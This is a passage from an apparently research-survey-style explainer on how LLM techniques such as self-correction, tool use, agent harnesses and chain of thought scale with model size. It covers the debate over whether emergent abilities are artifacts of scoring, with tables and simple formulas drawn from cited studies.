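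One test asks questions such as whether a grandfather or a grandson was uncomfortable using a phone to book a cab, without giving enough information to tell. The bias score is 0 when the answers show no stereotype and 1 when every answer other than "can't be determined" follows one. Without the instruction, the score stayed near 0 up to 22B parameters and then rose to about 0.20. At 175B, the instruction cut the score by about 43%, and the instruction with written reasoning cut it by about 84%. The small models had almost no bias to remove on this test, so their lack of improvement isn't evidence that they couldn't follow the instruction.

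A test on gendered pronouns gives better evidence for a threshold. It measures how closely a model's choice of "his", "her" or "their" for an occupation follows the real share of women in that job. Without the instruction, the correlation was about 0.6 at every size, so models of all sizes had room to change. The instruction lowered it only at 22B parameters and above. The next smaller model had 13B, so the range in which the threshold could fall is much narrower than for most thresholds from 2022.

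In the third test, the model was asked whether a law professor should admit a student to a class, and only the student's race varied. At 52B, the model was about 15% less likely to recommend a Black student than a white one without the instruction, and about 5% more likely with it. The instruction was to treat students equally, so the model overcorrected.

Researchers have since disputed both the 22B threshold and the ability itself. *Smaller Large Language Models Can Do Moral Self-Correction* (2024) argues against the threshold. *Moral Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models* (2024) combined a behavioural test with an analysis of the models' internal states. It concluded that models are not morally sensitive and cannot use outside feedback effectively when they correct themselves.

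### The dispute over unaided self-correction

By 2023 several groups had reported large gains from prompting a model to criticise and revise its own reasoning. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) repeated some of these experiments and traced the gains to the protocol. In the original versions, the software checked each answer against the answer key and stopped as soon as the model was right, so the model only revised wrong answers. Huang and colleagues ran the loop with and without this check, allowing at most two rounds of revision. Without it, the model decided for itself whether to keep its answer.

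| Model | Test | First answer | Revised, with answer key | Revised, without answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | CommonsenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4 | GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4 | CommonsenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | GSM8K | 91.5 | – | 90.0 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | CommonsenseQA | 84.0 | – | 83.0 |
| Llama-2 70B | GSM8K | 62.0 | – | 36.5 |
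| Llama-2 70B | CommonsenseQA | 64.0 | – | 36.5 |

Using the answer key sets f to 0 and in effect sets d to 1, so the formula reduces to (1 − a)·r and the score can't fall. For GPT-3.5, this implies a repair rate of about 35% on GSM8K and about 57% on CommonsenseQA. The CommonsenseQA rate is not far above the 50% that random guessing would achieve, since each question has five options and a model that knew its answer was wrong could pick another at random, twice if necessary.

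Without the answer key, every model lost points on both tests. GPT-3.5 kept its first answer about three-quarters of the time on GSM8K, and when it changed one, it more often made a right answer wrong than corrected a wrong one. On CommonsenseQA its score fell by 37.7 points in the first round, so it must have abandoned at least half of its right answers. Huang and colleagues suggest that the wrong options in this test often look relevant, and that asking the model to find problems pushes it towards one of them.

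Some of these losses are too small to mean much. GPT-3.5 took the full tests, but the other models answered only 200 questions each, so GPT-4-Turbo's one-point loss on CommonsenseQA amounts to two questions. GPT-3.5 lost only 1.2 points on GSM8K, but its loss on CommonsenseQA and both of Llama-2's losses are far too large to be noise. The researchers also tried three different prompts for the criticism step on GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2, and none made the final answers more accurate than the first ones.

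GPT-4 and GPT-4-Turbo lost less than Llama-2 because they were more likely to keep their first answers, which means a lower f. That fits the idea that self-critique harms stronger models less, but the models come from different developers and OpenAI hasn't published the sizes of the GPT-4 models. GPT-4 also had very little room to improve on GSM8K. At 95.5% accuracy, self-critique helps only if d·r is more than 21 times f·b.

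Self-correction can also appear to help because the first prompt was weak. Self-Refine (Madaan et al., 2023) raised scores from 44.0% to 67.0% on writing a sentence that contains a given set of words, but its criticism step described the task more fully than the first prompt did. When Huang and colleagues put the fuller instructions in the first prompt, the model scored 81.8% before self-correction, which then lowered the score to 75.1%.

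Comparisons also often ignore how many responses each method uses. In multi-agent debate, several copies of a model criticise each other's answers. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 scored 76.7% with a single answer and 83.0% with three copies debating for two rounds, which takes nine responses. A majority vote over nine independent answers scored 88.2%.

Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) surveyed the field up to May 2024 in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* and reached a similar conclusion. Excluding studies that used answer keys or weak first prompts, they found none that showed successful self-correction from prompting alone on general tasks. They make an exception for tasks where checking is much easier than answering, such as listing politicians born in New York, where the model can check each name separately. They think the bottleneck is the criticism (d and f in the formula), not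 the revision.

The results that favor larger models are mostly compatible with this. Saunders and colleagues trained their models on tens of thousands of human-written examples, including criticisms and revisions, whereas Huang and colleagues only prompted theirs. Kadavath and colleagues measured whether a model could rank its answers by how likely they were to be right, and never asked it to change one. Unlike a prompt that asks for problems, a probability lets the user trade missed errors against false alarms by choosing how low it must be before the model revises.

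### What training and outside feedback change

Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) measured both halves of the formula in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*. They asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash to solve problems from MATH, then to try again after a prompt that began "There might be an error in the solution above". They also fine-tuned the model in several ways on examples of self-correction. In the table, "repaired" is (1 − a)·d·r and "broken" is a·f·b, both as percentages of all problems.

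| Fine-tuning data | First attempt | Second attempt | Repaired | Broken | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6 | 41.4 | 4.6 | 15.8 | −11.2 |
| The model's own successful repairs | 55.4 | 41.2 | 5.4 | 19.6 | −14.2 |
| The same, plus right answers followed by right answers | 53.6 | 54.0 | 2.6 | 2.2 | +0.4 |
| Wrong answers paired with right ones | 52.4 | 54.2 | 5.4 | 3.6 | +1.8 |
| The same, plus right answers followed by right answers | 55.0 | 55.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

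The untrained model corrected about 10% of its wrong answers and made 30% of its right ones wrong. Where fine-tuning helped, it was almost entirely because the model spoiled fewer right answers. In the last row, the model had learned never to change its answer, so d and f were both zero and self-critique had no effect.

Kumar and colleagues identify two reasons why these methods fall short. The model can learn to give its best answer first and then barely change it. It can also learn to fix the mistakes in its training examples, which come from an earlier version of the model, but not the new mistakes it makes after training.

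SCoRe uses reinforcement learning on attempts the model produces during training, so the model always trains on its current mistakes. The first stage rewards good second attempts while keeping first attempts close to the original model's, which stops the model from learning to improve only the first attempt. The second stage rewards both attempts and adds a bonus for improving from one to the other. The bonus rewards repairs, which raises d·r, and a second attempt that spoils a right answer loses reward, which discourages f·b.

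On MATH, SCoRe raised the gain from self-correction by 15.6 points, from −11.2 for the untrained model to about 4.4. On HumanEval, a programming test, it raised the gain by 9.1 points. Given a fixed number of samples, SCoRe also did better using some of them for revisions than using all of them for independent answers, which was often not true of earlier self-correction methods.

Reasoning models now do much of their checking inside a single chain of thought. *Graph-Based Chain-of-Thought Pruning for Reducing Redundant Reflections in Reasoning LLMs*, the 2026 paper mentioned earlier, addresses the unnecessary checks, which use extra compute without changing whether the answer is correct.

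Outside feedback changes d and f directly. When a program runs a model's code against a set of correct tests, a failure proves that the code is wrong, so f is close to 0, and d depends on how many kinds of error the tests cover. A proof assistant checks every step of a formal proof, which almost eliminates both kinds of mistake. Kamoi and colleagues report wide agreement that self-correction works when reliable feedback is available. The CRITIC method improved the answers of GPT-3 and Llama-2 70B to arithmetic problems when they had access to a Python interpreter, but failed without it. Coding agents use the same kind of feedback when their harness runs the tests and returns the errors so the model can try again.

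Search engines are a less clear case. Several studies let the model search the web when checking its answer but not before writing it, so some of the measured gain may come from the search and not from the criticism. Running code doesn't raise this problem, because a program can't run before the model has written it.

Kumar and colleagues cite a 2023 study of code repair in which even strong models couldn't fix their mistakes when they saw the test cases but not the desired outcomes. Training can teach models, sometimes very small ones, to correct mistakes. In Self-Edit, a 2023 method that Kamoi and colleagues describe, GPT-3 wrote the code, a program ran it on test cases, and a 110M-parameter model fine-tuned for the task used the results to revise it.

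## Tools and agent harnesses across model sizes

A language model only produces text, so it uses a tool by writing a request for other software, called a harness, to carry out. Suppose a model has to work out how much a shop charges for 137 boxes at £24 each, and the prompt describes a calculator. The model writes a request in an agreed format, such as calculator(137 * 24). The harness recognises the format, pauses the model, does the multiplication and adds the result, 3288, to the text. The model then resumes and answers £3,288.

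To use a tool, a model must decide to call it, write the arguments, read the result and use the result in its answer. If it does each step correctly with probability s, independently of the others, it completes all four with probability s⁴, which is 41% when s is 0.8 and 89% when s is 0.97. If the model answers half of such questions correctly without the tool, using the tool would lower its accuracy when s is 0.8 and raise it when s is 0.97. So even a tool that never makes a mistake can help only models above a certain size.

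### The steps that weaker models get wrong

The chain-of-thought experiments of Wei and colleagues included SayCan, which tests only the choice of actions and their arguments. The model turns an instruction to a robot into a list of actions. If the user wants something that isn't a fruit, for example, the model should write find(energy bar), pick(energy bar), find(user), put(energy bar) and done(). With ordinary few-shot prompting, PaLM got 34.2% right at 8B, 65.8% at 62B and 80.8% at 540B. Chain of thought raised these scores to 40.0%, 70.0% and 91.7%, but lowered the 350M GPT-3 model's score from 12.5% to 0.8%. The test has only 120 instructions, so the 62B model's gain amounts to five more correct answers.

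Models can also fail when reading and using tool results. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) had eight models collect trade records from a simulated data service. Each model had to download every page, retry after errors, drop duplicates and summary rows, and submit the cleaned records. They scored each submission by F1, which is 1 when the submission contains all the right records and nothing else.

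Llama-3.3-70B downloaded records but submitted an empty file, and Qwen2.5-7B never made a valid submission. Both scored 0, although the Llama model has ten times as many parameters. They had trouble with the last step, copying the results into a new request, which takes about 54 tokens per record. Even strong models fail at this step when there are enough records to copy. On a task with 750 records, the limit on output length made a good score impossible, and the best of the six models tested reached only 0.127.

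GPT-4o always requested page 0 first, but the pages start at 1, so the service rejected the request. In 14 of 30 runs, the model then tried page 1 and solved the task. In the other 16, it repeated the same request four to nine times and submitted nothing useful. These failures were partly due to the error message, which carried the same "retry" flag as a temporary fault.

### Training models to call tools

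Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Toolformer*, fine-tuned models to call a calculator, a question-answering system, a search engine, a translation system and a calendar. They wrote only a handful of examples for each tool. Guided by these, a model inserted possible calls into ordinary text, and a program ran them. The researchers kept a call only if its result made the following words easier to predict:

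L⁻ − L⁺ ≥ τ.

L⁺ is the model's loss on the following tokens when it sees the call and its result. L⁻ is the lower of its losses with no call and with the call but no result. The researchers kept a call only if L⁻ exceeded L⁺ by at least τ, a cut-off they chose, and then fine-tuned the model on the text with those calls in it. Because the results of these calls helped the model predict the text, the training covers when to make a call as well as how to format it.

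Toolformer applied its fine-tuning method to GPT-2 models of 124M, 355M, 775M and 1.6B parameters, and to the 6B GPT-J. Tools didn't help the smallest models, but began to help at around 775M. Fine-tuning probably explains why this threshold is so far below most of those from 2022. The fine-tuned GPT-J often matched much larger models that had no tools.

*ReAct* (2022) describes a method that can work through prompting alone. An agent normally chooses from a set A of actions, such as searching Wikipedia. ReAct enlarges this set to

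Â = A ∪ L,

where L is the set of all pieces of text. At each turn the model can act and read the result, or write a thought, which changes nothing outside the model but stays in its context and can guide later actions. The prompt contains a few complete examples of thoughts, actions and results.

On questions that require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles, PaLM models of 8B and 62B did worse with ReAct prompting than with a standard prompt, chain of thought, or actions without thoughts. The researchers attributed this to the difficulty of learning both reasoning and acting from a few examples. After fine-tuning on 3,000 examples of successful attempts, ReAct became the best of the four methods at both sizes, and the fine-tuned 8B model beat every prompting method at 62B. The small models could therefore learn to use the tool, but they needed more than a prompt to do so.

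*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) examined ReAct on household tasks in AlfWorld, a text simulation. The gains came from the close similarity between the examples and the test tasks, not from interleaving thoughts with actions or from the content of the thoughts. Small changes to the examples, such as using synonyms, could disrupt the gains. The model size at which ReAct prompting starts to help may therefore depend on how closely the examples match the test tasks.

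### A calculator that the model doesn't operate

Wei and colleagues also tried giving models a calculator. After a model finished its chain of thought, a Python program recomputed each equation in it and carried the corrected results into later equations. The model didn't have to call the calculator, only write down the right equations. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, with gains in percentage points.

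| Model | MAWPS, chain of thought | With calculator | Gain | GSM8K, chain of thought | With calculator | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UL2 20B | 19.1 | 42.7 | +23.6 | 4.4 | 6.9 | +2.5 |
| LaMDA 137B | 57.9 | 69.3 | +11.4 | 14.3 | 17.8 | +3.5 |
| GPT-3 175B | 87.1 | 87.5 | +0.4 | 46.9 | 49.6 | +2.7 |
| Codex | 92.6 | 93.3 | +0.7 | 63.1 | 65.4 | +2.3 |
| PaLM 540B | 93.3 | 93.5 | +0.2 | 56.9 | 58.6 | +1.7 |

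On MAWPS, a collection of mostly easy word problems, the calculator helped the smallest model, UL2, most. PaLM had little room to improve, but that only partly explains the difference, because the calculator also corrected a smaller share of its wrong answers (3%, compared with 29% of UL2's).

A simple model accounts for both tests. Let e be the share of problems for which the model writes the right equations, and c the share of those in which it also does the arithmetic correctly. The score is about e·c without the calculator and e with it, so

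G = e(1 − c).

On MAWPS, UL2 wrote the right equations for about 43% of problems but got the arithmetic right in fewer than half of those. PaLM almost never made arithmetic errors. On GSM8K, UL2 wrote the right equations for only about 7% of problems, so a calculator could fix little. A calculator helps most when a model understands the problems but can't calculate reliably, as with UL2 on MAWPS.

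LaMDA's mistakes fit this account. Wei and colleagues read 50 of its wrong GSM8K solutions and judged 46% almost correct, with only a slip such as a calculation error or a missing step. The rest had serious errors of understanding or coherence. But the formula leaves out some side effects. On ASDiv, the calculator lowered PaLM's score by 1.3 points, perhaps because the program sometimes put a number in the wrong place.

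On MAWPS, chain-of-thought prompting alone raised UL2's score by 2.5 points and PaLM's by about 14. Adding the calculator brought the total gain to 26.1 points for UL2 but left it at about 14 for PaLM. The five models come from different families, so size isn't the only difference between them. Still, the calculator, which the researchers applied for the model, helped small models most, whereas ReAct prompting, which left the model to operate the tool, worked worst with them.

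### Harnesses that do the steps for the model

A harness can offer tools for the model to call, and it can also take over chores such as retrying a failed request. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues measured the effect of taking over chores by running their trade-data benchmark with two harnesses. The original harness retried downloads, fetched every page, removed duplicates and submitted the result, leaving the model to fill in a few slots. The stripped-down harness left all of this to the model.

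The researchers ran seven models five times each on the duplicate-removal task. With the original harness, all seven submitted identical data and scored a perfect 1. With the stripped-down harness, the four strongest models (Claude Fable 5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5) still scored 1, while GPT-4o scored 0.4 and the two weakest, GPT-4o mini and Llama-3.3-70B, scored 0.

Such a harness can do so much of the task that the score no longer depends on the model. Under the benchmark's original scoring, a script with no language model scored 96.8, compared with 97.5 for the leading models.

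### Harness-Bench

Most agent harnesses leave more to the model, and it is less clear which models they help. In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that on long tasks the harness often matters more than the choice between models of similar ability. This does not establish whether the harness matters more to weak models than to strong ones. Testing that requires running several models on each of several harnesses.

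Yao, Tan and colleagues (2026) ran that comparison in *Harness-Bench*. They combined ten models with seven harnesses, including Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and the open-source OpenCode and Goose, on 274 office, programming and research tasks. Each task consists of three to seven parts, and a program checks the files that the agent produces. The score for a task is

Q = g · Σ wⱼxⱼ,

where xⱼ is 1 if part j passes all its checks and 0 otherwise, the weights wⱼ add up to 1, and g becomes 0 if the agent breaks a safety rule. Yao and colleagues report the average of Q and two success rates: R0.8, the percentage of tasks with a score of at least 0.8, and R1, the percentage with full credit.

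Here, a model's sensitivity to the harness is the standard deviation (SD) of its seven average scores, one per harness. Scores in the table run from 0 to 100, and the last column gives the difference between the best and worst harness in R1.

| Model | Average score | Best harness | Worst harness | SD across harnesses | Range of R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 70.7 | 73.1 (OpenClaw) | 66.5 (Nanobot) | 1.9 | 9.1 |
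| GLM-5.3-Flash | 67.7 | 69.9 (Goose) | 64.8 (Codex) | 1.7 | 13.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 67.5 | 69.6 (Goose) | 64.2 (Nanobot) | 1.6 | 8.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 67.5 | 69.5 (Claude Code) | 64.5 (Nanobot) | 1.4 | 5.8 |
| GLM-5.3 | 67.3 | 70.3 (OpenCode) | 61.8 (Nanobot) | 2.5 | 13.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 67.1 | 69.5 (Codex) | 64.3 (OpenClaw) | 1.9 | 4.0 |
| Kimi-K3 | 66.0 | 69.5 (OpenCode) | 60.0 (Claude Code) | 2.9 | 7.7 |
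| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 65.8 | 68.3 (Codex) | 60.9 (Nanobot) | 2.2 | 6.2 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 57.2 | 59.6 (Hermes) | 52.2 (Nanobot) | 3.0 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 52.8 | 65.1 (OpenCode) | 25.9 (Goose) | 14.6 | 16.1 |

Stronger models were less sensitive to the harness. The rank correlation between average score and SD was −0.76, where −1 would mean that a higher-scoring model was always less sensitive. Yao and colleagues also correlated average score with the SD of the success rates, which gave −0.73 for R0.8 and +0.16 for R1. With ten models, +0.16 is indistinguishable from no relationship. So a strong model gets most of a task right with any of the harnesses, but the harness still affects how often it finishes everything.

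Full credit often depends on a detail that any model can miss. In a task on reviewing expense claims, 64 of the 70 model–harness pairs made the right main decisions, but 21 of those 64 omitted one relevant exception from the required references. Full credit is also a poor indicator of a model's strength. With OpenCode, Qwen3.8-27B earned it on 33.2% of tasks, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

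The correlation of −0.76 is weaker evidence than it looks because a model that fails badly with one harness gets both a high SD and a low average. Qwen has the lowest average in the table only because of its results with Goose and Nanobot, and its best score is more than five points above Gemma's. Ranking the models by best score instead of average weakens the correlation to −0.56, calculated from the published figures. Best scores are biased the other way, though, because a model whose scores vary more is more likely to have one high score.

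Leaving out Qwen gives −0.67, which falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance with nine models. The effect of size is also inconsistent within model families. GPT-5.6 Luna costs a twentieth as much per token as Sol and is presumably much smaller, yet it was less sensitive to the harness. GLM-5.3-Flash was also less sensitive than GLM-5.3, but DeepSeek's Flash model was slightly more sensitive than its Pro model.

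Some of the differences may be due to chance, because Yao and colleagues ran each combination only once per task. With GPT-5.6 Sol, Nanobot scored 6.6 points below OpenClaw, with a 95% interval of 3.0 to 10.2 points. Intervals this wide make it hard to rank the eight stronger models by their SDs, which range from 1.4 to 2.9.

Qwen's result with Goose is far too large to be chance, and the researchers found part of the cause in its run logs. In 261 runs, Qwen called tools that Goose doesn't have 69 times, and 68 of those calls were requests to read a file. OpenCode has a tool for reading files, while Goose expects the model to use the command line. Other models did so, but Qwen often kept calling the missing tool despite the error message, or found another way but failed to get the task going again.

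A harness can also cause failures. Nanobot shortens long conversations, and in 38 of 237 runs with DeepSeek-V4-Flash it replaced a tool's result with a notice before the model had seen the result. *Reasoning Is More Than the Model* also reports that harnesses can introduce systematic errors as well as help a model improve its work.

Small differences in reliability add up over a long task. Runs in *Harness-Bench* averaged about 16 requests to the model. If each request had an independent 1% chance of an error that the agent never fixed, 85% of runs would avoid such errors, compared with 44% if the chance were 5%. Agents recovered from about 90% of the tool-call errors that the researchers identified, so what matters is how often a model fails to recover.

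### Other comparisons between harnesses

Zhang, Motaali and colleagues also tested three models on 15 shopping tasks from τ-bench, in which the model acts as a customer-service agent. They changed only how the harness prompted the models for actions. The table shows how many tasks each model solved.

| Harness setting | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in tool calls | 11 | 10 | 10 |
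| Solved examples added to the prompt | 11 | 8 | 9 |
| Actions written as text | 10 | 9 | 10 |
| ReAct | 8 | 7 | 6 |

With solved examples, the gap between Sonnet and its smaller relative Haiku grew from 0.067 to 0.200, or from one task to three. This resembles the pattern of 2022, in which a technique hurt the smaller model but not the larger one. However, when the researchers repeated Sonnet's run with built-in tool calls, it solved 13 tasks instead of 11, a change as large as the effect of the examples on Haiku.

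Other researchers found that some of τ-bench's solved examples overlap with its test questions. The file they identified covers airline tasks, not the shopping tasks, but the Sonnet–Haiku comparison still needs caution. Leaked answers would normally raise scores, but no model did better with the examples than with built-in tool calls.

ReAct came last for all three models. The sample is small, but the result fits the view that models trained to call tools in a built-in format no longer benefit from a prompt that demonstrates a different format.

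In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev found that the choice of harness had little effect on success in programming tasks. They ran two models with three open-source harnesses on 50 tasks. Each model's pass rates with the different harnesses were within 8 percentage points of each other, and only the largest difference was statistically significant. The harnesses differed much more in tokens used per solved task, by up to 40 times.

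The financial software company Ramp compared 13 models on a programming benchmark, once in each model's own harness and once in a generic one that only allowed command-line access. In the blog post *Smart models probably don't need their own harness* (November 2026), micjm plotted the change in score against each model's rating on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests, and found that stronger models tended to lose less in the generic harness. GPT-6 Luna, rated 21, fell from 52.4% to 42.6%, while Claude Fable 5.2, rated 62, fell only from 73.4% to 73.0%. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 3.4 points higher in the generic harness than in its own.

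This is weak evidence. The models' ratings account for about 30% of the variation in the change (R² = 0.304), and the p-value is 0.051, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. GPT-6.1 Terra and Muse Wonder have nearly the same rating, 42 and 41, but one lost 9.8 points and the other 0.8. Developers may also train models on their own harnesses to different degrees, in which case the loss would partly reflect the amount of that training.

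## Why a technique's gain can change sign as models grow

A chain of thought replaces one hard prediction with several easier ones, but a single mistake along the way can spoil the answer. As with the steps of a tool call, a model that gets each of k steps right with probability p, independently of the others, succeeds with probability p^k. If the model has probability d of being right when it answers at once, the gain from chain of thought is

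G = p^k − d,

which is positive only when p^k is greater than d.

PaLM's scores on GSM8K can illustrate this. If every problem took four steps, the score with chain of thought would be p⁴, where p is the reliability per step, so p would be the fourth root of that score. Chain of thought would break even when p equaled the fourth root of d, the score without chain of thought.

| PaLM model | Score with chain of thought (%) | Implied p | Break-even p | Gain (points) |
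|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 4.1 | 0.45 | 0.47 | −0.8 |
| 62B | 29.9 | 0.74 | 0.56 | +20.3 |
| 540B | 56.9 | 0.87 | 0.65 | +39.0 |

The implied reliability p rises steadily with size, but the gain goes from a slight loss to 39 points because the score depends on the fourth power of p. When p is about 0.45, one more percentage point of reliability adds about 0.4 points to the score, and when p is about 0.87, it adds about 2.6. Over the same range of sizes, d rises only slowly.

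Four steps is only a guess at the length of a typical problem. With two steps, the implied reliabilities would be 0.20, 0.55 and 0.75, and with eight they would be 0.67, 0.86 and 0.93. They rise steadily in both cases. But the formula has a free value of p for each score, so it can fit any set of scores, and the fit is not evidence that the formula is right.

The formula matches what Wei and colleagues say about where chain of thought helps most. They name three conditions: a hard problem with several steps (a large k), a large model (a high p), and scores that barely improve with size when the model answers directly (a low d). For a problem with one step, writing out the step is almost the same task as answering, so p and d should be close and the gain close to zero. On SingleOp, a set of one-step word problems, they found negative or very small gains. PaLM 540B already scored at least 90%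 on problems this easy, which also left it little room to improve.

### What the step model leaves out

Real steps are not independent, because some problems are hard throughout and others are easy throughout. Suppose a model gets every step right on half of the problems and every step wrong on the other half. Its average reliability per step is 0.5, so the formula predicts 6% on four-step problems, but the model would score 50%. The implied values of p in the table are therefore not estimates of how often PaLM got a step right.

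The last-letter test varies only the number of words in a name, so it gives a rough check of whether each step stays equally reliable as problems get longer. PaLM 62B got more than 85% of two-word names right, which implies a reliability of at least 0.92 per word. At that rate it should have solved at least 78% of three-word names and 72% of four-word names, but it solved 59.6% and 13.4%. The steps became less reliable in longer problems, probably because all the examples in the prompt had two words.

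The formula also ignores errors that a model later corrects or that cancel out. These seem to have been rare in 2022. Wei and colleagues read 50 of LaMDA 137B's correct GSM8K solutions and found that the reasoning was correct in 48 and that the other two reached the right answer by luck.

Chains that never reach a usable answer matter more for small models. A model that finishes only a share u of its chains scores u·p^k. Suppose PaLM 8B failed to finish a fifth of its GSM8K chains. If it had finished them all with the same accuracy, it would have scored 5.1%, slightly above the 4.9% it got by answering at once, and its small loss would have become a small gain.

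### The errors that a larger model fixed

To see what improves with size, Wei and colleagues read 45 wrong solutions by PaLM 62B and sorted them by the correction each needed.

| Type of error | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Misunderstanding the problem | 20 | Cutting 4 feet of wire into 6-inch pieces: 4 × 6 = 24 pieces |
| One step missing | 18 | A $40 grocery bill with a 25% fee, a $3 delivery charge and a $4 tip: the answer omits the tip |
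| Other | 7 | Invented facts, repeated text, confused symbols |

PaLM 540B solved a substantial portion of the problems in all three groups. It converted the 4 feet of wire to 48 inches and got 8 pieces, and it included the tip to reach $57 instead of $53. On the full GSM8K test set, it scored 56.9% and the smaller model scored 29.9%, so it must have solved at least 38% of the problems that the smaller model got wrong.

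The missing steps fit the formula well, since one omission spoils an otherwise good chain. Misunderstandings fit less well, because a model that misreads the question goes wrong at the start, and its later steps may be good answers to a different question. The researchers call the analysis preliminary and the categories coarse.

Wei and colleagues give three reasons why some models are too small to benefit from chain-of-thought prompting. These models failed to copy a pattern to new symbols, even when the test problems had exactly the same structure as the examples. They were also worse at arithmetic, and their chains of thought often ended without a usable answer. Wei and colleagues conclude that a successful chain depends on several abilities that improve with size, including understanding the question, staying on topic and calculating.

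### The argument that jumps come from scoring

So far, the explanation has not needed any sudden change inside the model. Schaeffer's team makes a similar argument about emergent abilities in general. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo start from the smooth fall in a model's loss as it grows. If the loss on each token falls smoothly, the probability q of getting a token right rises smoothly. When an answer has m tokens and earns credit only if they are all right, and errors are independent,

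accuracy ≈ q^m,

while the expected number of wrong tokens is about m(1 − q). As q rises from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, accuracy on a five-token answer goes from 3% to 17% to 59%, but the expected number of wrong tokens falls evenly, from 2.5 to 1.5 to 0.5. A small test exaggerates the effect. With q at 0.5 and ten tokens, a model would get about one answer in a thousand right, so it would probably score zero on a test of 200 questions.

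Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on four GPT-3 models of different sizes, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Accuracy jumped with model size when the answers had four or five digits. When they scored the same outputs by edit distance, the number of tokens that must change to reach the right answer, performance improved smoothly. With more test questions, even the smallest model's accuracy was above chance.

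They then examined claims of emergence on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. Over 92% of the claimed cases were scored either by exact match with the right answer or by whether the model gave the right option the highest probability, though this is weaker evidence if most of the tests use those scores anyway. On multiple-choice tests where LaMDA's accuracy had jumped, the jump disappeared under the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the truth. The researchers also produced jumps deliberately by training image-processing networks whose performance improved smoothly with size, then scoring them by whether they classified every image in a set correctly.

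Wei and colleagues considered this explanation in their 2022 paper on emergence. They accepted that exact-match scoring could hide gradual improvement on long answers, but noted that jumps also occur on classification tests, where the answer is a single choice. They also argued that all-or-nothing scoring of the final answer can't explain why the quality of the intermediate steps rises above chance. On six BIG-Bench tests where scores jumped, they found that the loss on the right answers was already improving among small models whose scores were still near chance. This supports the idea that scores can hide progress, but it didn't let them predict the model size at which scores would rise.

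Multiple-choice scoring is also all-or-nothing, which is a good reply to the point about classification. On a two-option question, a model goes from no credit to full credit when its probability for the right answer rises from 49% to 51%.

### Evidence that some jumps remain

Some jumps remain even with smoother scores. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) plots test scores against training loss for more than 30 models trained on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. On eight of twelve tests, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four (MMLU, its Chinese counterpart C-Eval, and GSM8K in both languages), scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then climbed. Models of 1.5B, 6B and 32B parameters followed the same curve.

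Du and colleagues also tried smooth scores on the two exam tests. The probability that the models gave to the right option started to rise at the same loss. The Brier score improved earlier, but only towards 0.75, the score a model gets by giving each of four options a probability of 25%. A Brier score can therefore improve smoothly while a model only becomes less confident in its wrong guesses, which may explain some of the smooth curves in the earlier work.

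The 2025 survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* lists four tests on which jumps in performance remain under a different scoring metric, including modular arithmetic and writing words in the International Phonetic Alphabet. It also objects to the formula Schaeffer and colleagues used to detect emergence, which divides the range of scores by the median step from one model to the next. For four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, the formula gives 85/10 = 8.5, which is below the cut-off for emergence even though the last step is 70 points.

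Randomness in training can also produce real jumps. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports an experiment that trained models on addition from different random starting points and measured the highest loss on any token of the answer, which changes smoothly with the model's predictions. The results still fell into separate clusters, so some training runs had apparently found a way to solve the problem while others had not. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt changes that occur together in several smooth measures, such as word length and vocabulary, but these describe the text that models produce, not their scores on a task.

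Neither side claims the other is wrong about every case. Schaeffer and colleagues say that large models may have emergent abilities. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) finds that some abilities improve continuously when measured with smoother scores, but notes that other studies question how widely this holds.

The practical disagreement is about prediction. Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) compares the situation to an athlete training to clear a one-metre hurdle. The athlete's jumps get higher gradually, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply. A coach who knew the height of the jumps could predict success. But researchers may not know the parts of a complicated task until a model has solved it, so they have nothing equivalent to measure.

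### Whether the change of sign survives a smoother score

This dispute is about the shape of a model's score curve under one way of prompting, whereas a gain is the difference between two such curves. None of the studies above tests the same models with and without chain of thought using both kinds of score. Du and colleagues came closest, but they tested GSM8K only with chain of thought and scored it only by exact match.

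The gain can change sign without a jump. In the step model, p^k and d both change smoothly with model size, and the gain passes through zero where they cross. Replacing exact match with a smoother score would make the gain rise more gradually but wouldn't necessarily remove the crossing.

Changing the metric can still change the sign of a gain. Suppose a test has two questions. Without chain of thought, a model gives the right answer a probability of 40% on both, but gives a wrong answer a higher probability each time. With chain of thought, it gives the right answer 60% on one question and 5% on the other. The exact-match score rises by 50 points, because the model now gets one question right, but the average probability of the right answer falls by 7.5 points, from 40% to 32.5%.

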